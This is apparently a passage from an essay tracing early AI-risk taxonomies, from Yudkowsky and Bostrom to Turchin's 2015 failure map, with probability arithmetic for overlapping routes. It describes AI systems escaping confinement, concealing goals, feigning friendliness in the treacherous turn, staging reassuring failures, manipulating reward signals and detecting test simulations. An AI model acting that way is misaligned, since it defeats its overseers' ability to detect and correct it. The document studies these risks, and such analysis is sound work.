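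Another reader complained that the map mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation, and included things that were merely bad, such as fascism. Turchin replied that he meant to show only extinction risks, but a collapse or a dangerous ideology could make extinction more likely. He planned to list these on a separate line as "second level risks". This sensible change would let AI appear twice. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be an extinction risk, while the weaker systems in Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040 would be second-level risks until the collapse they helped to cause.

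The same reader noticed that the map had no category for voluntary extinction, which is also hard to place in the Oxford volume's scheme.

Turchin asked people to suggest risks missing from the map, but to send dangerous ideas to him privately. If any description of an idea might raise the chance of extinction, they were to mention only that it existed. He had offered prizes for improvements to an earlier map of ways to prevent catastrophe, but he offered none for this one because he worried they might make people too creative.

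### The AI failure map of 2015

In June 2015 Turchin presented a map devoted to AI at a Moscow meeting of readers of LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI. His English account is titled *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do many kinds of intellectual work. Some of the ideas are his own, but he credits most to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the eighth chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the blogs of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a Russian writer called "hitthelimit".

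The map sorts failures by how far the AI has developed:

- Before it starts to improve itself, an AI might already cause human extinction. Turchin considers this unlikely but lists several ways it could happen.
- While it is improving itself, an AI might use various means to break out of the place where its makers have confined it.
- After taking over the world, an AI might pursue goals that are plainly unfriendly, or carry out a flawed version of Friendliness.
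- At a late stage, an AI might stop working because of a technical or philosophical problem.

Sorting by stage is more useful than Yudkowsky's sorting by faulty part for deciding when to intervene, because a safeguard that works on a confined machine may be useless once the machine has escaped. But one fault can run through several stages, so an engineer still has to find out where it began, even if the map can show where the damage appears. For example, an AI's makers might give it the wrong goal before it starts to improve itself, it might hide that goal while it grows, and people might notice only after it has taken over.

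Turchin asks which would come first in an AI, dangerous goals or self-improvement. Following Goertzel, he thinks it logical that the goals would change first. For a short period, the AI would then have bad goals but not yet be able to hide them well, and people might use this time to protect themselves.

He qualifies this, because many goals are harmless on a small scale and dangerous on a large one. In his example, a thousand paperclips are good, a trillion are useless and 10^30 are an existential risk. If each paperclip weighs a gram, a thousand weigh a kilogram, a trillion weigh a million tonnes and 10^30 weigh as much as about 170 Earths. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could go from making the first kilogram to destroying the planet without changing its goal. Its makers would see it doing exactly what they wanted, so the warning period might never come. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking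 machine is dangerous for the same reason.

### AI that stops

The map includes the possibility that an AI halts. As an AI improves, it can solve harder problems in less time, until it can finish anything it has been asked to do, and then it stops. Turchin took this idea from hitthelimit and warned that hitthelimit would probably not agree with his simplified version. Hitthelimit suggested that halting might explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, although Turchin doubts that it is the whole explanation.

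One objection is that many goals, such as keeping people safe, never end. Turchin answers that an AI with such a goal might find a way to secure the result after it has stopped. Its halting would then not be an existential risk, provided its makers had stated the goals correctly. He also imagines an AI that accepts a theory of physics in which everything possible already exists. It might conclude that the number of paperclips is infinite and unchangeable, and that it has nothing left to do. He admits that this argument is simplistic and offers it only to illustrate the kind of reasoning that could make an AI stop.

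Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis machine is a reason to doubt that most AIs would run out of work, because it can always try to become a little surer of its proof. Turchin's evidence for how soon an AI might halt is Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which hostile AIs stop all visible activity after about ten years. He defends fictional examples as useful for explanation, but they are not evidence of how soon a real AI would halt.

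Turchin next argues that nobody can work out what to do from facts alone. Humans act because pain, instinct and emotion move them to. An AI that could rewrite its own code might see that any set of goals is arbitrary and simplify its own goals to nothing. Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi supports the opposite conclusion, because an AI that judges changes by its present goals has a reason to keep them, however arbitrary they are. Turchin's argument holds only if the AI already prefers simple goals to the ones it has.

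One reader pointed out that even a Friendly AI could endanger humanity if it stopped while controlling all the robots. Kaczynski described the same dependence, except that here the machine switches itself off. The danger comes from people's reliance on the AI, so it would exist even if the AI's goals were perfect.

### AI that doubts experience

Turchin also considers consciousness. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Some philosophers argue that such beings are impossible. Turchin suggests that an AI using the same logic might become unsure whether it exists or is merely possible, because its calculations would come out the same either way. It might then halt, or it might turn people into zombies because it saw no loss in doing so.

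In the second outcome, people would keep talking and working, but nobody would experience anything. This would count as extinction under the definition Greaves considers, which requires sentient life, but not under a literal reading of Bostrom's. Competition leads to a similar end in Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, whereas here a single machine causes it through a mistaken belief.

Turchin concludes that an AI can't be friendly if it has no experiences of its own or doesn't believe in them. The second condition is more convincing. A machine that thinks experiences are an illusion has no obvious reason to protect them, but a machine without any might still protect people's experiences if it believed them when they said those experiences matter. Yudkowsky's 2001 design would allow for this, because it treats what the programmers say as evidence about the right goals.

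Turchin called the map a draft and expected readers to improve it, because the information in his earlier maps had almost doubled after publication. He planned a companion map of proposed solutions, and returned to the failures in a 2018 classification written with Denkenberger.

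## Which routes the schemes distinguished and whether they are independent

The early writers often gave the same danger different names, so the table below compares their schemes route by route. "Analysed" means a writer explained how the route leads to disaster, if only in a few sentences, and "mentioned" means a passing remark or a note. In the 2001 column, "absent" means none of the named failures describes the route, although the document is long and a remark elsewhere in it might touch on the route. The marks for the Oxford volume cover its AI chapter, the editors' introduction and Caplan's chapter.

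| Failure route | 2001 design document | 2002 article | 2008 Oxford volume | 2008 Russian monograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal installed | Analysed | Analysed | Analysed | Unknown |
| Right goal misread | Analysed | Absent | Analysed | Unknown |
| Reward or goal system corrupted | Analysed | Absent | Mentioned | Unknown |
| Concealed error | Analysed | Absent | Mentioned | Unknown |
| Takeover by an upload | Absent | Analysed | Mentioned | Unknown |
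| Rule by the system's controllers | Absent | Analysed | Mentioned | Unknown |
| Erosion by competition | Absent | Analysed | Mentioned | Unknown |
| Deliberate misuse | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Unknown |
| AI below human level | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown |
| AI combined with other hazards | Mentioned | Mentioned | Analysed | Unknown |

The last column is unresolved because Turchin's later remarks about his monograph show only that he explored how one catastrophe can lead to another, not whether AI was one of those catastrophes.

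A wrong goal is the only route fully analysed in all three other columns. Otherwise the 2001 document and the 2002 article hardly overlap. Yudkowsky looked for faults inside the machine, while Bostrom focused more on who or what would end up in control. This may have been a division of labour, since Bostrom gives the badly programmed superintelligence only a few sentences and refers readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's document for more.

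### Marks that need explaining

Bostrom describes a machine that converts the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. In his explanation, its makers mistakenly turned a subgoal into a supergoal, so the fault lies in the goals they installed. The case also looks like a misread order, and a reader who rejects his explanation could change "absent" to "analysed" in the second row.

The 2008 chapter has one example of a corrupted measure of success. Programmers sometimes wish for a "Do What I Mean" instruction, which would make a computer follow their intentions instead of their code. Yudkowsky imagined somebody defining this as maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code. A superintelligence might then rewrite the programmers' brains so that they were perfectly satisfied. This would corrupt the people who are supposed to judge the program, whereas in Eurisko the corruption was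 inside the program itself.

The chapter's smile-seeking machine unintentionally conceals an error, but the AI in the 2001 Nightmare Scenario pretends to be Friendly. In a later paper from the same institute, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) also warned that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", because they couldn't achieve their goals if people destroyed them first.

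The table lists uploads as "mentioned" for 2008 because Yudkowsky mainly argued that AI would arrive before them. But he also thought that an enhanced mind substantially smarter than a human would be a global catastrophic risk if it went insane. When he asked how much damage an evil enhanced human could do, he first considered whether such a person could build a self-improving AI. If so, the upload route would lead back to the routes at the top of the table.

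Both "rule by the system's controllers" and "deliberate misuse" are marked for 2008 because of Caplan's note about a nation that uses an AI breakthrough to subjugate the others. The 2002 mark for misuse also depends on a note, in which Bostrom admits that enhanced intelligence could make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions and that dictatorships could use surveillance. He adds that people can also use hammers to crush skulls, and that these technologies still seem well worth promoting on balance.

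None of the failures in the 2001 document involves programmers who want to rule, although it discusses programmers at length. Yudkowsky treated them as people who might be mistaken. His ideal AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and he wanted a real one to respect their intentions about how independent of them it should become. If such an AI worked, its makers couldn't use it to impose their own preferences on everyone else. That is a reason to want one, but it doesn't protect against people who prefer an obedient AI.

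### The gaps

The clearest gap in the schemes is AI below human level. In the 2001 document, a young AI might drop a refrigerator on a passer-by, but it doesn't threaten humanity until it grows up. Bostrom dismisses a war against robots, but the robots he considers are roughly our equals. The 2008 chapter allows for hostile AIs too weak to do global damage, and counts them among the safer possibilities. Nobody described a catastrophe caused by the combined effects of many weak systems, like the one Kasirzadeh imagines for 2040.

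Bostrom's scheme also lacks an entry for deliberate misuse of AI. He did put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among his bangs, and he worried about a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" with an engineered virus. His bangs are mostly named after whatever kills people, so a disaster caused by an AI-designed virus would presumably still go under viruses. Some misuse of AI may therefore fall under entries that don't mention AI.

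The combinations are also narrow, since the other hazard in the passages marked in the last row is always nanotechnology. Bostrom wrote that an upload might perfect nanotechnology designs, and Yudkowsky feared that tiny, powerful computers would let somebody produce an AI by brute force. Neither passage discusses the Russian false alarm of 1995 or what might have happened if a faulty program had been advising the officials.

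A route missing from a taxonomy may still be possible. Bostrom allowed for this by adding "something unforeseen" to each of his lists. This helps in estimating the total risk, but it helps less with prevention because nobody can design a safeguard against an unknown danger.

### Bostrom's direct method

Bostrom's "direct way" to estimate humanity's chance of creating a posthuman world is to subtract the sum of the disaster probabilities from one. If these are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

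chance of success = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ).

The sum is exact only if the list is complete and no two disasters on it can both happen. Whether the second condition is met depends on what the figures measure. Suppose an engineered virus kills everyone in 2060, and a badly programmed superintelligence would otherwise have done so in 2080. If each figure is the probability that a danger is the one that actually destroys humanity, only the virus counts, because humanity can die out only once, and the sum is correct. But if each figure is the probability that a danger would be fatal *if nothing else struck first*, this history counts under both headings and the sum is too high.

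Bostrom ranked his bangs by how likely each was to cause extinction, which fits the first reading. The condition is harder to meet across categories. For example, a tyrant who controlled the first superintelligence might rule a narrow posthuman world for a thousand years, until a physics experiment destroyed it. The tyranny would be a shriek and the destruction a bang, but humanity would have lost its future only once, so an estimator should count only the shriek.

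Bostrom also lists questions that an estimator would want to answer first, such as whether nanotechnology can be kept under strict control for a long time and whether superintelligence will come before advanced nanotechnology. The answer to the second would change the figures for nanotechnology, uploads and superintelligence together. A wrong answer to one such question will distort several entries at once, often in the same direction, though the probabilities of mutually exclusive disasters still add up correctly when the disasters have a common cause.

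Bostrom's "indirect" arguments, such as the one from the absence of any sign of aliens, don't require guesses about particular technologies, and dividing a danger into more entries can't change their result.

### Five routes at 5% each

The total risk depends on how the routes are related. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five AI routes, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If at most one can do so, the total risk is 5 × 5%, or 25%. If they are independent, the chance that none does is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%, so the total risk is about 22.6%. The two results are close because unlikely independent events seldom happen together.

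Now suppose that none of the five can happen unless a certain event happens first, and that this event has a probability of 20%. If it happens, each route has an independent 25% chance. Each one still has an overall chance of 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, so somebody who looked only at the list would notice no difference. But the total risk is now

0.20 × (1 − 0.75⁵) ≈ 15.3%.

The gap widens as the list grows. With twenty routes at 5% each, simple addition gives a total risk of 100%, and a twenty-first route would raise it to an impossible 105%. The total for twenty routes is 64.2% if they are independent and 19.9% if they depend on the same event, as before. In the second case, adding more routes could not raise the total above 20%.

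The shared event also changes how much a safeguard reduces the total risk. A perfect defence against one of the five dependent routes lowers the total from 15.3% to 13.7%. The reduction is only 1.6 percentage points, even though the route has a 5% probability, because in most cases where it would have caused a disaster, another route would have caused one too. If defences already block the other four routes, blocking the fifth lowers the total by the full 5 points. Halving the probability of the shared event would lower the total to 7.6%, a larger reduction than blocking any three of the routes would achieve.

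### Which routes need a sudden takeover

Many of the routes in the table share the premise that one system quickly becomes superintelligent and gains decisive power, though not all of them need every part of it.

A wrong, misread or corrupted goal can make any machine do local harm, but the machine can destroy humanity's prospects only if it can overpower everyone who would stop it. Bostrom states this condition explicitly for the badly programmed superintelligence. How quickly the machine gains power matters because people who had years to watch it might correct its goal or build other machines to oppose it. Speed matters less when the error is concealed, since an AI that hides its intentions well could wait.

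Bostrom's upload scenario depends entirely on a sudden takeover, as does the scenario in which a small group takes over the world by controlling the first superintelligence. A repressive world government could also come to power in other ways, so that route depends only partly on a sudden takeover.

Yudkowsky and colleagues brought several routes together under this premise in 2010. An AI might have other uses for the energy that people need to live. One that developed under evolutionary pressure might value only its own reproduction, for which they cite Bostrom's 2004 essay. They conclude that many different designs could cause human extinction if people developed them "to the point of an intelligence explosion". In the example above, this supports a high chance of disaster once the shared event has happened, but gives no reason to put the chance of the event itself above 20%. They argue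 separately that the explosion would be fast, partly because plenty of cheap hardware may already be available to the first capable AI, but they concede that improvements could become harder to find.

Three routes don't need the premise. An AI below human level doesn't meet it by definition. A terrorist could get help with a weapon from a machine that couldn't take over the world. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper almost requires the premise to be false, because a single system with decisive power would be a singleton, which is his proposed way of stopping harmful competition. Combinations of AI with other hazards may or may not need the premise. An AI that invents nanotechnology in a week fits it, but an AI could make an existing weapon slightly easier to build without meeting it.

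The whimper is especially useful to an argument for taking AI risk seriously because of how it relates to the other routes. Suppose it also has a 5% chance, all of it in histories without a sudden takeover. It then can't occur alongside the five routes that depend on a takeover, so adding it raises the total from 15.3% to 20.3%. A sixth route that depended on the takeover, with the same 5% chance, would raise the total only to 16.4%.

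Several routes therefore make a stronger case than one mostly when they depend on different assumptions. If Yudkowsky was right that AI will come before uploads, the upload route disappears and the other routes in the table are hardly affected. If Hanson was right that no single project is likely to get far ahead, nearly all the routes through a wrong goal, a hidden error, an upload or a ruling group become much less likely. Competition, misuse and weaker AI would remain. The early schemes fully describe only the first of these, so without a sudden takeover, most of their case for worrying about AI rests on Bostrom's whimper scenario.

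### Whether a long list exaggerates the risk

A sceptic might object that these lists make AI look more dangerous by dividing one scenario into many. A superintelligence that fills the galaxy with smiling faces could appear under "wrong goal installed" or "right goal misread", depending on what its makers wanted. Someone who gives it a 5% probability in each category and adds the two counts the same danger twice and gets 10%. Listing machines that pursue smiles, proofs and communism as three separate dangers could also inflate the total, because it is hard to give a vivid story a very low probability. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the effect of dividing a question in this way as a possible bias in their survey.

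The objection is correct about careless addition. Dividing a danger into kinds gives no new evidence that it will happen, so if a wrong goal has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chances of catastrophe from each particular wrong goal must add up to 5%. An estimator can guard against the error by estimating the total first.

Lumping can cause the opposite error. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI may have to make a million successive changes to its own code without any of them being catastrophic. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying the AI's goals, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Someone who treated "goal system corrupted" as a single item, and considered only how reliable each change was, could greatly underestimate the risk.

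Dividing dangers can also help people choose safety measures, which doesn't require adding up the risks. Turchin and Denkenberger's later *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists several dozen scenarios. They conclude from the number of scenarios that there is "no one simple solution", and that safety measures have to suit each level of AI development.

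The research that Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed in 2010 also varies with the route. They wanted computer scientists to study machines that can modify themselves without changing their goals. For uploads, they suggested that evolutionary theorists look for ways to prevent dangerous competition and that social scientists work out suitable laws. They hoped international cooperation could avoid an arms race that "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win. These measures address different problems, since such a race could still happen after someone proved that a machine's goals were stable, and a treaty wouldn't reveal a mistake in those goals.

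This answers the sceptic on prevention but not on the total, and even on prevention there are exceptions, because one safeguard can cover several rows. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky recommended that designers assume an AI will have absolute power, since a design that would hurt people under that assumption is wrong anyway. A design that passed this test would deal with the first four rows together, whether or not a sudden takeover happened, but it wouldn't help if somebody else built a machine that failed the test.

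A limit on how capable AIs may become would target the premise that the routes share, and in the example it would help more than a defence against any single route. But Yudkowsky thought deliberately limited AIs would make no difference unless they were strong enough to defeat unlimited ones or prevent people from building them. Otherwise, somebody would eventually build an unlimited AI and the original problem would return.

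## From the early categories to the malignant failure modes of 2014

Bostrom's 2014 list of AI failures has three entries, and none corresponds exactly to a bang, crunch, shriek or whimper. He had published a short article on the ethics of AI in 2003 and revised his four categories in 2013.

### The paperclip example of 2003

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists ways in which superintelligence would differ from other inventions, including that it need not share human motives. It might serve humanity or one particular person without any wish to rebel. Or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom later describes a design mistake that produces such a machine, which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

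In the 2002 article, the machine that consumes the solar system is working on a mathematical problem, which a person might sensibly want solved. The machine in the new example makes far more paperclips than anyone would want, which shows more clearly that an extremely intelligent machine can have a pointless goal. The goal also has no natural end, since the machine can always make another paperclip.

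Bostrom traces three bad outcomes to a single cause, the failure to give the machine "the supergoal of philanthropy". Its creators might build it to serve only themselves. Well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake and end up with the paperclip machine. More subtly, a mistake might lead to a "false utopia", which looks desirable to us now but lacks things essential to human flourishing. In 2002 the paperclip machine would have been classed under bangs and the other two under shrieks, but by 2003 he was already grouping all three by what had gone wrong with the goal.

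He also thought a superintelligence could help people work out what they meant by a request, so that careless wording would do less harm. But this works only if the machine's goal is already to do what they meant.

### The four classes of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity" as the dividing line between categories. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

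| Class of 2013 | What happens | Closest category of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is hopelessly flawed | Shriek, and the evolutionary whimper |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them | Other whimpers, such as conquest by aliens |

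The new classes fix several defects. The slow extinction of ordinary humans, which had no category in 2002, now belongs in the first class. The new classes also divide whimpers by whether the fault was present when the civilisation matured. If a mature civilisation splits into rival groups of machine minds whose competition is bound to destroy what people value, it counts as flawed from the start. Subsequent ruination applies only to a civilisation that began well, and Bostrom thinks all we can do about that now is try to give it a good start.

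AI fits most naturally under flawed realization. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines without consciousness, which resembles the "uninhabited society" of his 2004 essay. The new dividing line also makes it easier to classify a machine that holds humanity back. The outcome is stagnation if the machine prevents technological maturity, and flawed realization if it reaches maturity itself.

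The name of the first class is misleading, however, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Suppose the hospital machine from the earlier example kills every human. If it then switches itself off, the outcome is human extinction. If it keeps running but only checks for microbes, the outcome is permanent stagnation. If it goes on to master nature, the outcome is a flawed realization. Each case now falls into a definite class, but the classes still separate disasters with the same cause and the same victims. People also still need to agree on what is valuable before they can call a mature civilisation flawed.

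### What makes a failure malignant

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) turned from the fate of civilisation to the ways a project to build a superintelligence could fail. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines a failure as malignant if it results in an existential catastrophe. In *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace instead writes that a malignant failure "involves human extinction". That is too narrow, since people can survive some of the malignant failures Bostrom lists.

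A malignant failure leaves no chance to try again. It also requires the makers to have succeeded in building something extraordinarily capable. Grace compares it to typing the wrong address into a satellite navigation device, which will still give good directions, but to the wrong place. If the wires inside the device were connected wrongly, it probably wouldn't work at all.

According to a summary of the chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom also expects many benign failures. A small error in a machine's goals becomes malignant when the machine has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power over all other intelligences that nobody can correct it.

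### Perverse instantiation

In *perverse instantiation*, the AI does what its makers asked, but in a destructive way they didn't foresee. For example, an AI asked to make people smile might act directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of improving their lives.

Grace considers the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its makers meant. The answer is much like the one Yudkowsky gave Hibbard in 2006, that knowing what they meant doesn't make it the machine's goal. Adding prohibitions may not help. If the makers forbid the machine to touch facial muscles, it can still change brain chemistry, and they can't forbid methods they haven't thought of.

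An AI whose goal is to maximise a reward signal might likewise manipulate the signal, as in the 2001 document's accounts of wireheading. Grace thinks an AI may be more prone to this than animals are, because it may have much better access to its own internal states.

The basic idea is much older than AI. Grace mentions genies and King Midas, and says the story *With Folded Hands* had apparently applied it to AI by 1947. A reader of her notes pointed out that fictional genies often trick people on purpose, whereas this sort of AI would not want to be contrary. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in 2001, when he contrasted the "diabolic" and "golemic" versions of the Devil's contract.

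### Infrastructure profusion

In *infrastructure profusion*, an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, and people lose what they need to live. The examples are an AI that makes paperclips and an AI that works on the Riemann Hypothesis.

A modest goal may not prevent this. Suppose an AI's only goal is to have made ten paperclips, and it is 99.9% sure that it has. More sensors and computers would raise this to 99.99%. The AI builds them because, by its own standard, a gain of 0.0009 is better than none. If its goal also included a penalty of 0.001 for using the extra resources, the penalty would outweigh that gain and the AI would stop. But its makers would have to measure every resource that mattered and set the penalty high enough.

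Grace suggests other limits, such as short time horizons, aversion to risk, and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Some of her readers preferred "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a solution that is good enough. An AI that needed to be only 95% sure it had made its ten paperclips could stop at once. But a plan that consumed the solar system would also meet the 95% standard, so the AI's makers would still need to give it a reason to choose the smaller plan.

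Another reader proposed ordering an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, while the world went on as usual. He argued that an AI that couldn't understand "as usual" couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. But a paperclip is much easier to define than which changes to the world are normal, so an engineer might manage the first but not the second.

Grace also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to dominate people. Bostrom had made the same distinction in his paperclip example. Pinker's point counts against the idea that an AI would be hostile by nature, but Bostrom's argument doesn't assume hostility or a desire for power, because an AI may take resources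 simply to achieve an unrelated goal.

### Mind crime

*Mind crime* is harm an AI does to minds it creates inside the machine. An AI might simulate people in great detail to learn about human psychology, then destroy the simulations afterwards. If the simulations are conscious, this would kill a large number of people. The AI might also create such minds to blackmail someone by threatening to hurt the simulations, or to make outsiders unsure whether they are simulations themselves.

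One of Grace's readers doubted that mind crime is malignant in Bostrom's sense, because humans outside the machine could carry on with their lives and such a crime could easily happen twice. The objection holds if the episode is brief. Another reader thought the importance of mind crime depended on how much of it occurred. An AI that mistreated simulations only until it was mature enough to recognise that this was wrong might still do far more good than harm. But if it filled most of the reachable universe with suffering minds, that would be an existential catastrophe even if every human outside was safe.

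A third reader connected mind crime with the argument that we may live in a simulation. If there were 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion apparently real ones, and nobody could tell which kind they were, each would have a 90% chance of being simulated. Anyone who dismissed the welfare of simulated people would then probably be dismissing their own welfare.

### How the question changed

Bostrom's 2002 categories depend on what humanity loses, whereas the first two modes of 2014 depend on how a machine pursues its goal. In perverse instantiation, the harmful outcome, such as the frozen smiles, fulfils the goal. In infrastructure profusion, the harm comes from the means, as when the machine dismantles the Earth for material to make something else. These modes are more informative to an engineer than "bang" because they suggest different safeguards. Better descriptions of the desired result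 might prevent the frozen smiles, while limits on resources would be more useful against the paperclip factories.

The failure modes don't specify what survives. The smile machine might leave people alive, which would be a shriek, or kill them and make artificial faces instead. Mind crime fits the new principle less well than the other two modes because its name describes who suffers. An AI could commit it while pursuing almost any goal, including one its makers had stated correctly.

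The modes can also overlap. The wireheaded AI of 2001 that filled solar systems with ever larger numbers would satisfy its goal in a way nobody wanted and would also need an enormous amount of infrastructure.

### Forerunners of the 2014 modes

In the table, "documented" means a citation connects the texts, and "close" means the ideas match but no citation shows where Bostrom got them.

| Idea in chapter 8 | Forerunner | Connection |
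|---|---|---|
| Perverse instantiation | Devil's contract (2001), false utopia (2003), smile-seeking machine (2008) | Close |
| Infrastructure profusion | Riemann Hypothesis machine (2001), mathematical problem (2002) | Documented, through the 2002 article |
| Infrastructure profusion with a modest goal | Convergent subgoals and the endless checking of a proof (2001) | Close |
| Mind crime | None among the failures named in 2001 or the lists of 2002 | Absent |
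| Treacherous turn | Nightmare Scenario (2001) | Close |

Bostrom edited the volume that contains Yudkowsky's example of the smile-seeking machine, so he almost certainly knew it. In the acknowledgements to his own book, he thanks Yudkowsky, Hanson and Cirkovic, among many others, and says that the book has too many influences to document fully. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that he thought of an idea independently.

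The early category closest to mind crime is the third bang on the 2002 list, in which we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down. In mind crime, we instead build the machine that runs the simulation, and the victims are inside it.

### The machine that consumes the solar system

The mathematical problem may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An Alignment Forum entry says that the idea, in slightly different words, "possibly originates" with him, but it cites no publication and gives no date. It also connects some variants with *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, a science-fiction novel by James P. Hogan. The edit history of LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* shows that its author added the article so that an updated version of Yudkowsky's 2001 document could link to it. The article's account of the example is therefore not independent of Yudkowsky's.

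Yudkowsky gave two explanations for the disaster, a failure of foresight and a wrong supergoal. In 2002, Bostrom kept only the second. He didn't name the problem, and he referred readers for further analysis to Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* (reference 35), the 2001 draft that preceded version 1.0. Bostrom cited the same draft in his appendix, where he mentioned a friendly superintelligence as a possible singleton.

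The citation proves that Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work when he published the article, but not that he took the example from it, since he recommends the draft for further analysis and doesn't credit it as the source of the example. Both men might have heard the idea from Minsky or from somebody who repeated it.

In 2003 Bostrom replaced the mathematical problem with an example about paperclips. He cited version 1.0 of Yudkowsky's document for the idea of friendliness but gave no source for the paperclips. In 2014 he used both examples, with the Riemann Hypothesis as the mathematical problem.

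Its meaning had changed by then. In 2002 the lesson was that programmers shouldn't turn a subgoal into a supergoal. But the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips shows that a modest-looking goal can lead to the same disaster, even when it is the goal the makers intended. The remedy therefore has to limit how the machine pursues a goal as well as which goal it has.

### The treacherous turn

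An earlier part of chapter 8, reprinted in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, explains why the makers might have no warning of this. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. When researchers then test a more general AI in a confined environment, it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they release it.

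In what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it becomes more intelligent. When it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world according to its own values.

The AI in Yudkowsky's Nightmare Scenario also pretends to be Friendly, but only after an error has destroyed its original goals. Bostrom's AI can have the same goal throughout. In his example, the goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first the AI can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable. Later it works out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. It may hide the plan until nobody can resist, but it has no need to if it is already strong enough.

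This makes detection harder. Programmers with Yudkowsky's flight recorder could search for a deceptive thought, but in the sponsor example the AI has none until it thinks of using the electrodes. A complete record up to that point would show it honestly trying to please the sponsor.

Bostrom also suggests that an AI might accept being shut down if its programmers were likely to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who examined it would think they had learned something and trust the next system more. Yudkowsky had expected several dozen obvious catastrophic failures before a hidden one. If an AI can stage a failure, those earlier failures may mislead the programmers instead of warning them.

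One of Grace's readers proposed testing an AI in a series of nested simulations, so that it could never be sure it was in the real world and could safely turn against its makers. Another replied that the AI could detect a simulation by experiment, because simulations simplify physics. A third objected that the AI would first have to know what real physics looked like. Nested tests might therefore work best on an AI that has learned little about the outside world, but its makers would eventually want to use it in that world.

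### What the 2014 list leaves out

Bostrom treats competition among digital minds, the main AI whimper of 2002, separately from the malignant failure modes. This makes sense, because the whimper doesn't require any machine to malfunction. He discusses it in chapter 11, on "multipolar" scenarios, in which no single agent is in control. Two of the chapter's section titles, "Would maximally efficient work be fun?" and "Unconscious outsourcers?", match the two scenarios of his 2004 essay. In later sections he considers whether a singleton, his proposed remedy for the whimper, might form after the transition to machine intelligence.

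A takeover by an upload is also missing. An upload starts with a human's values, so it may have no programmed goal to fulfil wrongly. In chapter 2 the book discusses whole brain emulation, its term for uploading, as a path to superintelligence, and in chapter 14 it considers whether to promote research on it.

Some of the faults that Yudkowsky listed in 2001 also fall outside the three modes. One of Grace's readers suggested adding "value drift", in which changes to an AI's code stop it from doing what its makers asked. Bostrom's 2003 article makes the same point as Yudkowsky's Gandhi example, that an AI would not deliberately abandon its goals. Chapter 7 of the book also has a section on goal preservation. This argument applies to changes the AI chooses, but not to an accidental error that damages its goals before it can prevent the damage.

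Both the 2002 lists and the 2003 article included rule by the machine's owners, but it is not one of the three malignant failure modes of 2014. If a small group builds a superintelligence to rule the world and it obeys them, the project has succeeded by their standards, even if everyone else fares badly.

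## What the AI risk catalogues of 2015 to 2018 took from the early schemes

Yudkowsky's 2001 document was the only early scheme devoted entirely to AI. Three longer catalogues of AI dangers followed between 2015 and 2018. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote one. Kaj Sotala wrote another for the Foundational Research Institute, a group that studies risks of extreme future suffering. Turchin wrote the third with David Denkenberger of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

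A later writer may cite an early text, use its terms, repeat its examples or sort dangers by its rule, but any of these can be misleading evidence of influence. A citation may be a courtesy, a term may come through a third text, and an example may spread by word of mouth, as the machine that consumes the solar system possibly did. A sorting rule would be the most important borrowing, because it determines what a list can contain. But there are a limited number of ways to sort dangers, and two writers can arrive at the same one independently.

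The superintelligent hospital machine from the discussion of Bostrom's categories is a convenient test case. Its designers gave it the goal of reducing the number of sick people to zero, and in one version of the example it killed everyone.

### Yampolskiy's timing and causes

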